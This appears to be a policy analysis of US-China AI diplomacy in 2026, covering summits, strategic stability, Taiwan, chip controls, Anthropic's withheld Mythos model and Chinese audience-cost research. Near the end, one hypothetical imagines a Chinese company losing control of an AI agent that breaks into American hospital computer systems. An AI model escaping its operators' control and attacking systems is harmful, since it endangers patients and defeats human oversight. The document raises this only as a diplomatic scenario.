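In Shenzhen Trump told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said the United States would not allow regulation to stifle it. Reports differ on the kind of regulation he meant. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, says he opposed "robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay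 zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish news agency, says he opposed "globalist" regulation. Anadolu's wording rules out only international rules, but IANS's could also cover American law. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry also recorded Trump calling in Shenzhen for cooperation on super intelligence, though it described no specific safety mechanism.

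An administration can hold both positions because sharing information costs its companies much less than accepting limits.

| Proposal | Likely effect on American AI companies | Administration's position |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about serious AI incidents | Little until an incident happens | Agreed in September |
| Exchange of testing practices | They may have to share some methods | Bessent expects it |
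| Exchange of practices for human control | Little, unless Washington turns them into rules | Bessent expects it |
| Joint governance of AI with China | Could slow new models | Trump opposes it |
| Global rules on AI | Could slow new models | Trump opposes them |

The leading country has the most to lose from a limit that applies equally to everyone, since only it would give up a lead. Bessent went further in May, saying that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead. If so, slowing American companies would also weaken China's reason to negotiate. His explanation is only partly convincing, because Chinese experts have their own worries about losing control of AI, and those would remain if China caught up.

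An incident channel helps two governments understand an accident, but it does little to prevent one. Comparing test methods could help prevent accidents, but only if companies run the tests and act on the results. Trump has called fears that AI threatens humanity a "hoax" and says the Justice Department already serves as a guardrail, but prosecutors usually act after the harm is done. Many Americans seem to want more than this. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

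### The argument at home

Some former officials support the talks because of what American diplomats could learn from them. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, described dialogue as "self-preservation from a national security standpoint". She said that Washington gets "visibility into where China is going" with AI through talking, and learns what has succeeded or failed there. In her view, refusing to talk makes it harder for a government to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

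This case for talks holds even if Washington distrusts Beijing and the two sides reach no agreement. Better knowledge could also prevent a miscalculation in which Washington overestimates China's progress and rushes out unsafe systems to stay ahead. But Chinese officials can learn from the same meetings, and they have good reason to hide weaknesses from people who hope to exploit them. How much the Americans learn also depends on who attends. In Geneva, where Beijing sent mostly foreign policy specialists, they probably learned more about China's diplomatic position than about its AI systems.

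Harding objects that talks can become a substitute for results. In September he advised American officials to doubt that any guardrail they could not verify or enforce would meaningfully constrain China. He wanted Washington to define stability as an absence of Chinese coercion, because a relationship that merely kept the leaders talking might restrain the United States while Chinese pressure continued. One possible example in his paper is an arms package for Taiwan worth more than $14 billion, which the White House was still reviewing and which he expected Beijing to try to delay further.

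Chu's argument answers only part of this. Diplomats can learn something from talks even if China breaks every promise it makes, but that doesn't justify delaying an arms sale or loosening a control to keep the talks going. However, Harding found in June that the United States had obtained its economic deals at the first summit of 2026, in Beijing, without compromising national security. His warning is about what the United States might give up for future summits.

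Members of Congress disagree largely about what American law should require. They are considering several bills to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposes heavy regulation and a moratorium on AI development because "we'll lose the race to China", though he also wants a balance between innovation and oversight. Others in both parties have called for action since the incidents with AI agents. Bipartisan negotiations in the Senate stalled, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz said in September that he hoped to move forward after the November elections.

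Some AI company leaders think the government should go further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed that laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

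Johnson would reply that even a short delay helps China. That depends on the size of the American lead, and Harding, who opposes concessions, considers the United States well ahead in both hardware and software. If he is right, the country could probably wait two or three months once without losing its lead, though repeated delays might use it up.

Johnson's argument is also weaker against a delay that both countries observe, since neither would gain on the other. The delay would have to be verified, as Harding demands, because a government that cheated could overtake one that kept its word. It would also need a president willing to negotiate limits with Xi, which Trump has said he does not want to do.

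## What does China want from the talks?

Beijing wants several years of predictable relations with Washington, so that China's economy and AI industry can grow without new American restrictions. It also wants the United States to limit its ties with Taiwan and to treat China as an equal in writing rules for AI. In 2026 Chinese officials also began seeking protection from powerful AI systems that China neither owns nor controls.

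### Time and technology

Chinese leaders have made commercial concessions to Trump fairly readily. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* that buying aircraft and farm goods leaves China's industrial model untouched. In Liu's view, China can therefore afford the purchases if it gets "time, predictability, and recognition" in return. China also has domestic reasons to want a quiet period, which Semafor lists as high debt, youth unemployment and a property slump.

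Xi said in May that the presidents' new formula would guide the relationship for "the next three years and beyond", which covers the rest of Trump's term. Wang Yi added that relations "should not be like a roller coaster" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings*, 2026). Joe Mazur of Trivium China, a Beijing consultancy, thought the new language reflected a wish for "more institutional guardrails" around both competition and cooperation (CommBank, *Xi promotes 'strategically stable' ties after Trump summit*, 2026).

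Beijing also wants the US to loosen its limits on technology. Xi complained about export controls in general at Woodside in 2023. At the White House in September 2026, he applied the complaint to AI, saying the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" (*President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, September 2026).

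Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai regard advanced chips as the most easily verified test of whether both sides are sincere about AI. They wrote in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) that China was willing to discuss AI safety but unlikely to accept "conditional approval", in which Washington licenses selected sales, as a substitute for fair market access. They believe that accepting such terms could mean recognising American authority over the supply chain. That helps explain why Beijing has hesitated even over Nvidia H200 chips that Washington was ready to sell. Chinese leaders seem to care more about ending American control over what China may buy than about getting any particular chip.

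So far they have made little progress. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist whom Asia Times (2026) quoted in July, predicted that the September talks would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no compromise on export controls. He was too pessimistic about the risk measures, since the governments agreed on an incident channel. But the outcomes China published after the summit included no new access to American chips.

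### Two meanings of "constructive strategic stability"

In Beijing in May, the presidents agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither nuclear power has reason to strike first. The new phrase is much wider. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* describes it as China's attempt to frame the whole relationship, political and economic as well as military. But the phrase was not purely a Chinese invention, since the US government had adopted the term "strategic stability" in February, as Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, points out. Her comment appears in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum on DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy.

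The two governments explained the phrase very differently. The American column below draws on the White House fact sheet of May 2026. The Chinese column draws on Wang's briefing and on *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, May 2026), which gives Xi's own definition.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
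| Basis of the relationship | "Fairness and reciprocity" | Cooperation as "the mainstay", and the three joint communiqués |
| Competition | No limit on it | "Within proper limits", and not a zero-sum game |
| Disputes | Two new boards for trade and investment, the "cornerstone" of the agreement | "Manageable differences" and continuity of policy |
| Peace | Shared positions on Iran and North Korea | "Expectable peace", with respect for each side's core interests, political system and right to development |
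| Trade | Boeing aircraft, farm goods and rare earths, with figures | "Generally balanced and positive outcomes", without figures |
| Taiwan | No mention | "The most important issue" between the two countries |
| AI | No mention | No mention |

The American account mostly lists transactions, while the Chinese account mostly lists rules for American conduct. The three joint communiqués, from 1972, 1979 and 1982, are the basis of the two countries' diplomatic relations. In the 1982 communiqué, Washington said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. "Core interests" is Beijing's term for matters on which it will not compromise, Taiwan above all. An arms sale or a new chip restriction could count as a breach of strategic stability under the Chinese definition, but nothing in the American fact sheet would make it one.

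In September the presidents added a word. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) reported that the relationship would now rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Two of those words were Washington's, but Wang Yi gave all three a Chinese meaning, which Wang Qi's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) set out in the state-run *Global Times*:

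- Respect covers sovereignty and territorial integrity, which for Beijing includes Taiwan.
- Fairness means settling differences by consultation and not pursuing "unilateral absolute advantages".
- Reciprocity means equal sovereignty with no hierarchy, and the rejection of "hegemony and bullying".

Wang's definition of fairness conflicts with Bessent's aim of keeping the American lead in AI. The two governments can therefore endorse the same commitment and later accuse each other of breaking it. If Washington tightened chip controls again, American officials might expect a routine protest, while Chinese officials might think the US had broken a promise between the presidents. The talks are meant to prevent this kind of misjudgement.

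Even a vague phrase can be useful. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, cautions against overreacting to this one but calls both sides' agreement to it "notable and promising" (*Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations*). Two Chinese scholars, Sun Chenghao and Zhang Xueyu, argued in *Building a Relationship Based on Strategic Stability* (2026) that the idea would solidify if the governments improved crisis management and kept producing practical results. The action plan that Trump and Xi promised in Shenzhen should show whether they can agree on anything more specific.

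### Taiwan

Liu argues that Taiwan is central to what Beijing means by stability: "Washington wants economic calm; Beijing wants political caution." Xi warned in May that mishandling Taiwan could lead to "clashes and even conflicts". Wang then said that the two sides could devote more energy to cooperation if Washington handled Taiwan properly, but that the entire relationship would be in jeopardy if it did not. AI talks would presumably be at risk too.

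Beijing wants the United States to say that it opposes Taiwanese independence. American presidents have usually said only that they do not support it. The weaker wording leaves room for Taiwan and China to settle the matter themselves, while the stronger would put Washington on China's side. In May Wang offered only an "impression" that the United States did not accept Taiwan's moving toward independence. In September Xi asked Trump to "adhere to" a position of opposing it, as though Washington already held that position. In Shenzhen two months later, Trump said that the United States "does not support" independence, according to Xinhua, so even by China's own account Xi had not obtained the change.

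Beijing may be gaining more from the delay of a US arms package for Taiwan than from anything said about the island. Trump told reporters after leaving China in May that he and Xi had "talked a lot about Taiwan", and he later called the package a "negotiating chip". Feifei Hung of the Asia Society warned in the DigiChina forum that Taiwan's fate increasingly depended on negotiations in which it took no part.

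Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS, in the same forum, thought Taiwan's position was stronger than Liu and Hung did. He argued that Trump could not downgrade American support for Taiwan without endangering his own AI ambitions, because the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC supplies the processors that American AI companies need. American imports from Taiwan had recently exceeded those from China for the first time in decades. He called Taiwan's economic success its best defence against being pushed aside.

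Powers-Riggs gives a strong reason to doubt that Washington would abandon Taiwan, but a weaker reason to expect it to resist smaller requests. Postponing an arms sale or changing a diplomatic phrase does not interrupt the supply of chips, so a president who wanted a successful summit could agree to either with little immediate harm. The White House fact sheet does not support either reading very well, because American officials left Taiwan out and so avoided both endorsing and contradicting China's position.

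### From doubting Mythos to fearing it

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 but withheld the model from the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Most were large American companies, and no Chinese company took part.

Lizzi Lee, who studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society, told DigiChina that Chinese officials first saw Mythos as American hype, or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access to AI. China's technology press took the model more seriously. *Claude Mythos*, the ChinaTalk newsletter's collection of translated reactions, found "slightly-grudging esteem" and few loud doubts about the model's abilities. Commentators were more suspicious of Anthropic's motives. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, imagined the company selling cyber defence to customers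 who shared its values, and compared this to collecting protection money.

Some analysts in China saw a danger to the country almost at once. The China-based staff of IDC, a market research firm, pointed out that Chinese banks, power companies, hospitals and government offices relied on open-source software in which Mythos had already found serious flaws. Glasswing's members could learn of those flaws and repair them quickly, but Chinese firms would have to find them on their own, so their systems would stay open to attack for longer.

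Lee reported that by May official scepticism had turned into a similar concern. Beijing worried that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and deny them to China while Chinese telecoms, infrastructure and logistics remained exposed. She thought this gave China "a real incentive" to support a protocol on misuse, escalation of cyberattacks and crisis communication. In August Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, told a United Nations meeting in Xi'an that some models were "reportedly capable of attacking critical infrastructure" (*Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*, 2026).

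Warnings and crisis calls would address only part of this concern, because they do not repair software. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, suggested that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of frontier models. The two governments announced no such arrangement in September, and American officials who worry about Chinese hacking would have good reason to object to one.

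### Does Xi mean it?

Xi's public language on AI changed during the same months. China's full readout of the 2023 Woodside summit had mentioned AI only as a field for cooperation. On 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must always remain under human control. He also spoke of measures to "forestall loss of control" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026). In another DigiChina forum, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, in Germany, identified this as his first known reference to loss of control specific to AI.

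Xi repeated the call for human control in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Washington he added that the two countries should jointly prevent misuse. According to the Chinese readout of the Washington talks, Trump agreed that AI concerns "the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate on it. The White House had not published its own account by the following morning, as Stan noted in *'Always under human control'* (2026).

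Analysts disagree about how much of this reflects real worry. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, said that Chinese leaders used to mention safety only briefly or at the end of their speeches. She linked its new prominence to the quality of Chinese models, because the dangers of frontier AI seemed distant until those models came close to the frontier. But she also thought that China needed to address safety to be credible as a global leader, and she left open whether the shift was "strategic or opportunistic".

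Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, is more suspicious. In *China's Mythos Moment* (2026), he compared the Shanghai speech to Xi's 2017 speech at the World Economic Forum, where Xi presented China as a counterweight to Trump's tariffs. Beijing later put economic pressure on South Korea, Japan and Australia when security disputes arose. The Shanghai speech partly supports Schneider's suspicion. Immediately after the line on human control, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a familiar Chinese objection to export controls.

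The word "control" adds to the uncertainty because, as Arcesati points out, in Chinese policy it can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. When Xi promises controllable AI, a Western researcher may think of a system that cannot deceive its developers, while a Chinese regulator may think of one that cannot criticise the Communist Party.

China's conduct is better evidence of its aims than its speeches are, but so far that evidence is mixed. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a powerful model, at about the time of the Shanghai conference, and ChinaTalk's contributors saw no sign of close official scrutiny beforehand. Lu noted that China still imposed only modest requirements on the underlying models. But Reuters reported in July that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. Chinese companies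 would lose customers and influence under such limits, so imposing them would be a fairly credible signal. Arcesati cautions that even then the motive might be to stop know-how from leaking abroad.

Chinese leaders' fear of attacks on their country's networks is probably sincere, because it follows from self-interest and Chinese analysts voiced it before Xi did. The evidence that these leaders worry about losing control of China's own AI models is weaker. The talks may be able to succeed without that second worry, because a government that fears a cyberattack has reason to answer an incident alert whatever it believes about the longer-term dangers of AI.

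### Security officials and developers

Chinese officials disagree about what to protect. Lee describes a contest between "security hawks" and "development boosters". The hawks would accept American chips only for a short time, until domestic ones can replace them, while China's leading AI companies want the computing power now. Beijing also sees AI agents as a chance to get ahead of the United States, and Lee expects it to both promote and write rules for them.

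Open models divide the two groups further. Anyone can download such a model and run it, so its developer cannot withdraw it after discovering a danger. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees the popularity of Chinese open models as a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. For the security services, however, a free model with the abilities of Mythos would give every enemy of the state a hacking tool. Schneider argues that the security services have a strong motive to resist openness because the harms fall on them, while the benefits are spread thinly across the system.

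He saw a 65% chance that China would first release its own Mythos-class model only to trusted organisations. A colleague gave that outcome and an open release 45% each, and another, Irene Zhang, thought it most likely that the state would keep such a model secret. These are informal guesses, but their spread shows how little outsiders can tell about which group is winning. Another contributor pointed out that almost everyone with the expertise to brief China's leaders also has a stake in the AI race.

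Some advocates of development care more about using AI in industry than about building the most advanced models. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June that the country's greatest advantage "was never about building the largest model", but lay in its many industries and uses for AI. If he is right, a joint limit on the largest models would set China back less than it would the United States, which would give the US government another reason to refuse one.

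Chinese negotiators can offer alerts and exchanges of views relatively safely because neither would affect these disputes, while a promise to restrict open models would.

### Rules for AI beyond Washington

China also seeks influence over AI rules among countries without frontier laboratories. At the Shanghai conference Xi celebrated the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led body based in the city. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and AI centres with regional groups including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Thirty countries would get access to a Chinese weather warning system. Asia Times counted AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South.

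Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". In August, Sun Xiaobo objected to letting a few countries and companies "monopolize AI resources" and called the United Nations the main channel for global rules. But Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI.

Chinese commentators suspect that Washington wants to write the rules itself. The Fudan researchers pointed to Bessent's remark in May that the United States would put its "best practices" and "values" into AI and "roll those out to the world". Chen Xia thought Washington was using the bilateral talks for the same purpose, and that China only wanted a fairer say. But Beijing also likes to deal with Washington one-to-one. In May its foreign ministry justified the AI dialogue by calling China and the United States the "two leading AI powers"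 (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), which is hard to reconcile with equal rights for other countries.

Schaefer sees the new organisation as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get Chinese technology into poorer countries. She finds the offer more attractive than most, because many governments cannot afford the best American models, but notes that China's earlier attempts to found such organisations have had little success. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina doubts that Beijing would put its promises of diversity ahead of its politics. For example, she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the language model that Taiwan is building from its own government data and minority languages.

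Partners elsewhere make China less dependent on American approval and may encourage it to hold out for better terms on chips. They are little help with Mythos, which an American company controls.

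## Why do prestige and domestic messaging matter so much to Chinese leaders?

Xi Jinping has never won a competitive national election, so he cannot claim a mandate from voters. The Communist Party justifies its rule largely by results, such as economic growth, public order and China's standing in the world. When an American president treats Xi as an equal, the party can show that standing to Chinese citizens on the evening news, but a public slight undermines its claim.

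The party's own account of history makes prestige matter more. It describes the years from the First Opium War, which began in 1839, to the Communist victory in 1949 as a "century of humiliation" at foreign hands, and credits itself with ending it. Leaders who tell that story have trouble ignoring a foreign government that seems to humiliate them. A leader who loses respect abroad also gives other senior officials something to complain about. It is hard to tell how much this worries Xi, since China removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and he has no open challenger.

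### Status and face

In international relations, status means a state's accepted rank among other states. A government can build warships on its own, but it needs other states to recognise its status, and recognition from the most powerful state matters most. An American president can therefore offer China something valuable while giving up very little.

Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko, in *Status Seekers* (2010), borrowed from psychologists' work on how groups protect their self-esteem. They described three ways a state can respond when it thinks others rank it too low:

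- **Social mobility:** it adopts the leading states' rules and joins their institutions. China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 fits this.
- **Social competition:** it tries to beat the leading state at its own game, as in the race to build frontier models.
- **Social creativity:** it looks for a different field in which to excel. Founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai arguably belongs here.

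Larson and Shevchenko thought China and Russia would cooperate more if Washington found ways to recognise their status. Yong Deng's *China's Struggle for Status* (2008) traced how Beijing, isolated after its 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests, worked to win acceptance as a responsible great power.

Status is hard to isolate as a motive, because governments want many of the same things for other reasons. China would want advanced AI even if nobody admired it for having it. Ceremony is better evidence that governments care about status, because they bargain over red carpets even though a red carpet has almost no practical use.

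The sociologist Erving Goffman used "face" to mean the favourable image that anyone claims in front of others and can sustain or spoil, though Western writers often treat it as a Chinese peculiarity. In *How to find a face-saving way out of the US-China trade war*, Kai He argued that both governments had reasons to negotiate during the 2025 trade war but feared that any unilateral gesture would look like capitulation. He suggested that Beijing publicly invite the Americans to China, or that a neutral country broker a meeting on the sidelines of a regional summit. Trump and Xi agreed their truce around such a summit, so neither had to travel to the other's capital.

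### Bargaining over protocol

Governments rank visits by foreign leaders. In Washington, a state visit ranks highest and includes a 21-gun salute, an arrival ceremony on the White House lawn and a formal dinner. A working visit may be little more than talks and a meal. In 2006, Beijing wanted a state visit for President Hu Jintao, but George W. Bush's White House offered an "official visit", with lunch in place of a state dinner. Chinese officials still called it a state visit.

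At the welcome ceremony, an announcer introduced the Chinese anthem as that of the Republic of China, the formal name of Taiwan's government. A supporter of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that Beijing bans, heckled Hu for several minutes, and Bush later apologised. Chinese state media did not report the heckling, so it probably embarrassed Hu more among officials and foreigners than among the Chinese public.

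When Barack Obama landed in Hangzhou for the G20 in September 2016, no rolling staircase was waiting at the main door of Air Force One, so he left by a lower exit on the plane's own steps. A Chinese official shouted at a White House aide, "This is our country! This is our airport!" Some American commentators suspected a deliberate snub. A Chinese official told the *South China Morning Post* that the Americans had turned down the staircase because its driver spoke no English. Obama advised reporters not to make too much of it. Outsiders still don't know whether anyone meant an insult. Jervis's work on misperception suggests that people on each side will have believed the version that fit their existing view of the other.

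In 2026 both presidents did more than protocol required. Xi's September trip was the first state visit by a Chinese leader in more than a decade, according to ABC News' *Trump will be at the airport to greet Xi* (2026). Trump met Xi on the tarmac instead of waiting for him at the White House, which ABC News' *China's Xi kicks off state visit to Washington* (2026) described as rare. AP's *Trump welcomes China's Xi Jinping to Washington for state visit* (2026) reported a 100-foot red carpet, a 21-person honour cordon and a flyover. By the state dinner, Trump was speaking of a "truly great friendship", a phrase CBS News' *Trump welcomes China's Xi for state dinner at White House* quoted in its headline.

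Xi returned the gesture by meeting Trump at the airport in Shenzhen. Ng reported that Xi had not done this for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. A band played both anthems, although Trump was there for a regional summit rather than a state visit. A video of Trump pulling back the curtain of his limousine to look at the night sky then spread on Chinese social media, where some users took it as a sign of how safe he felt in China.

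In Shenzhen, Xi also hosted the first three-way meeting with Trump and Vladimir Putin. Trump had pushed for the meeting, but analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought it let Xi pose as a central player in world affairs. That benefit did not depend on the joint declaration, which the same analysts called vague.

Such honours set a standard for the next visit. After Trump's greeting in September, Xi would have looked cold if he had sent a deputy to the airport in November. A plainer reception for Xi in Miami could now look like a demotion, even if nobody in Washington intends one.

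### Two accounts of one meeting

Xinhua gave the honours prominent coverage. Its report on Xi's arrival in Washington, *Xi kicks off highly-anticipated US visit in grand welcome* (2026), put the "rare planeside welcome" under its first subheading. Two days after the summit, Xinhua published a list of Trump's "special arrangements", carried by Guangming Online as *Trump's special arrangements for Xi's U.S. visit* (2026). All seven items were ceremonial or social, including the 21-gun salute, tea with the Trumps and a tour of the National Archives. The White House also celebrated the occasion, though the title of its fact sheet, cited by CBS News, put "a fair and reciprocal relationship" before the "historic state visit".

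The Shenzhen meeting allows a closer comparison because Trump spoke publicly beforehand. The table shows Xinhua's account of the meeting next to Trump's opening remarks as Ng reported them.

| Subject | Xinhua's account | Trump's opening remarks |
|---|---|---|
| The relationship | Xi calls on both sides to steer the "giant ship" of relations, and praises the "new vision" he and Trump established | He has a "very special relationship" with Xi |
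| Trade | Trump says that trade and investment have continued to grow | A new trade board has brought "greater balance to a very lopsided relationship" |
| Farm goods | Trump wants both sides to cooperate more | He will ask Xi to "do more for our farmers" |
| Iran | No mention | It "cannot have a nuclear weapon", and energy must flow through the Strait of Hormuz |
| Taiwan | Xi warns of "major setbacks", and Trump says he does not support independence | None reported |
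| AI | Xi wants it under human control, and Trump wants cooperation on "super intelligence" | None reported |

Xinhua's report opened by presenting Xi as the statesman setting the course, and it recast American demands as shared aims. Trump had called the trading relationship lopsided and said he would ask China to buy more. In Xinhua's version, he makes no demands of China, says his friendship with Xi is growing stronger, and congratulates the hosts on a successful summit. According to AsiaOne, Beijing also left out other topics, including the trade truce, China's farm purchases, rare earths, chip controls and two detained Americans. Mentioning any of these would have shown Chinese readers their government either making concessions or failing to get what it wanted.

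The comparison is a little unfair to Xinhua, which was summarising a whole meeting, while Trump was making short remarks before it began. Xinhua's English reports are also aimed at foreigners as much as at the Chinese public. The White House edits its accounts too, as when it omitted Taiwan in May.

### What the Chinese public dislikes

Several researchers have tested whether Chinese leaders face audience costs, meaning a loss of domestic approval for backing down from a public promise. If the government could use its control of the news to present any retreat as a triumph, leaders would face no such cost, and foreigners could discount their public promises. The researchers described an invented crisis to Chinese respondents, randomly varied what the government did, and compared approval.

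Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults in three waves in 2014 and 2015. In the first two waves, 3,261 people read about a country that invades its neighbour. One group read that China stayed out, while another read that China threatened to act and then did nothing. Disapproval was 12 percentage points higher in the second group.

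The size of that effect is uncertain. It was 5.6 points in the first wave and 14 in the second. Only about 200 people in the first wave read each version, which gives a margin of error of roughly nine points, so that result could be due to chance. The second wave was about twice as large, and 14 points is well outside its margin of about six. The respondents were also internet users who had signed up for surveys, and were younger, better educated and more urban than the country as a whole.

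In the third wave, respondents also disapproved when China promised to join a UN peacekeeping mission and then pulled out. Their main reason was the damage to China's international reputation, which suggests that ordinary citizens care about status much as their leaders do.

*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague threats that it did not carry out. Approval also rose when the government justified restraint by promising future success, or when it recalled past injustice by foreign powers. Chinese leaders can apparently sound fierce without losing much support at home, provided they do not say exactly what they will do.

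They can also prepare the public for a retreat. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, used a survey experiment from 2015 about a conflict between China and Japan. Four approaches made a concession more popular than it would have been with no explanation:

- pledging economic sanctions in place of force
- describing China as a peaceful nation
- pointing to the harm that a conflict would do to China's development
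- accepting mediation by the United Nations.

In a fifth version, China backed down after American military threats, and approval fell below that baseline, especially among nationalists and hawks. American pressure may therefore frighten Chinese leaders while also making it harder for them to retreat.

These experiments measure public approval, not the public's power over leaders. Li and Chen's respondents said they would complain through the media, government offices and the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Li and Chen suspect that leaders worry most about online anger turning into street protest. That seems plausible for a war scare over Taiwan, but much less so for a broken promise about testing AI models, which few citizens would hear about.

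Chinese officials also have a reason to exaggerate public pressure. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* observes that Beijing often tells foreign governments that popular nationalism limits its room for compromise, even though it has extensive means of controlling opinion. *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) explains when outsiders might believe this claim. Protests are risky for an authoritarian government to allow and difficult to suppress once they have started, so allowing them is more informative than a diplomat's complaint. Beijing permitted anti-American protests in 1999, after an American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade. In 2001, it signaled that it wanted a settlement by preventing protests after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane.

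### Private concessions and public wording

Together, the experiments favour quiet diplomacy. Chinese leaders can meet a private demand from Washington and present the result as their own choice, for the sake of peace or development, but they may have to refuse the same demand if Washington makes it publicly and backs it with a threat.

*Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* found similar attitudes toward trade in a survey of 2,506 Chinese adults, which the Carter Center, an American non-profit, and Emory University conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. In the survey, 57% expected a balanced agreement with the United States, 29% expected large American concessions, and only 5% expected large concessions from China. If a new trade war began, 62% wanted Beijing to retaliate even if that hurt their own economy. Xi could probably persuade these people to accept an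 even exchange without difficulty, but obviously backing down would shock them.

Each president might tell his own public that he had won. Quek and John Koo tested this during the trade war, in work summarised in *Faculty members*, a set of research abstracts from the University of Hong Kong. Some ways of presenting a retreat as a victory reduced the political damage to the Chinese government, but American leaders could undo this by using the same language, even when the United States was the one backing down. Trump's habit of announcing "historic deals" may therefore make the next Chinese concession harder to obtain. It would also help explain why Beijing gave no figures for its purchases in May.

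The same problem could arise with an AI incident. Suppose a Chinese company loses control of an AI agent that then breaks into American hospital computer systems, and Beijing privately hands over records of the incident. If the White House announces that it forced China to confess, Chinese officials will hesitate to share records again.

However, a Chinese leader who keeps a crisis quiet risks being underestimated, though going public may provoke the reaction he wanted to deter. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, put a hypothetical crisis to 799 international affairs experts, mostly in the Indo-Pacific. While the two sides handled it in private, American experts were the most confident that China would back down. When Chubb added angry Chinese public opinion to the scenario, the Americans, British and Australians were the most likely to raise their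 estimates of China's resolve. But Chinese publicity also pushed analysts more towards standing firm, or even a military response, than towards caution.

Public wording involves a similar trade-off. Vague commitments such as "human control" are safe for Xi because no citizen could easily catch him breaking them, but Washington learns little from them. Li and Chen's peacekeeping result suggests that breaking a specific public promise would hurt him politically if people found out.

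### What ceremony buys

If recognition makes Beijing more cooperative, it is worthwhile for Washington to offer it, because a flyover is a far smaller concession than one on an arms sale or a chip licence. The Shenzhen meeting offers modest evidence for this. A new American rule restricting China's access to AI chips took effect that day, but Xi continued the warm welcome he had begun at the airport. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters in an article carried by AsiaOne that the Chinese see such "noises as a natural part of the relationship". Xi has also put his own reputation behind the friendship with Trump, so a sudden break would embarrass him.

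But Beijing had a more practical reason to stay calm, since the trade truce was due to expire on 10 January and it wanted an extension. The older protocol disputes also suggest that prestige matters less than the effort spent on it would imply. On the day of the muddle over a missing staircase at Hangzhou airport, Obama and Xi still formally brought their countries into the Paris climate agreement, which both governments wanted.

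Sceptics go further and say that ceremony rewards China for doing nothing. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs an institute at Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, told Reuters that the three meetings of 2026 had achieved Xi's goal to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". If Xi can get a state visit, a tarmac greeting and a summit with two other great powers without giving up much, he has little reason to offer more. Kuo's criticism is fair on trade, but it applies less to the AI talks because continued talking is part of what Washington wants.

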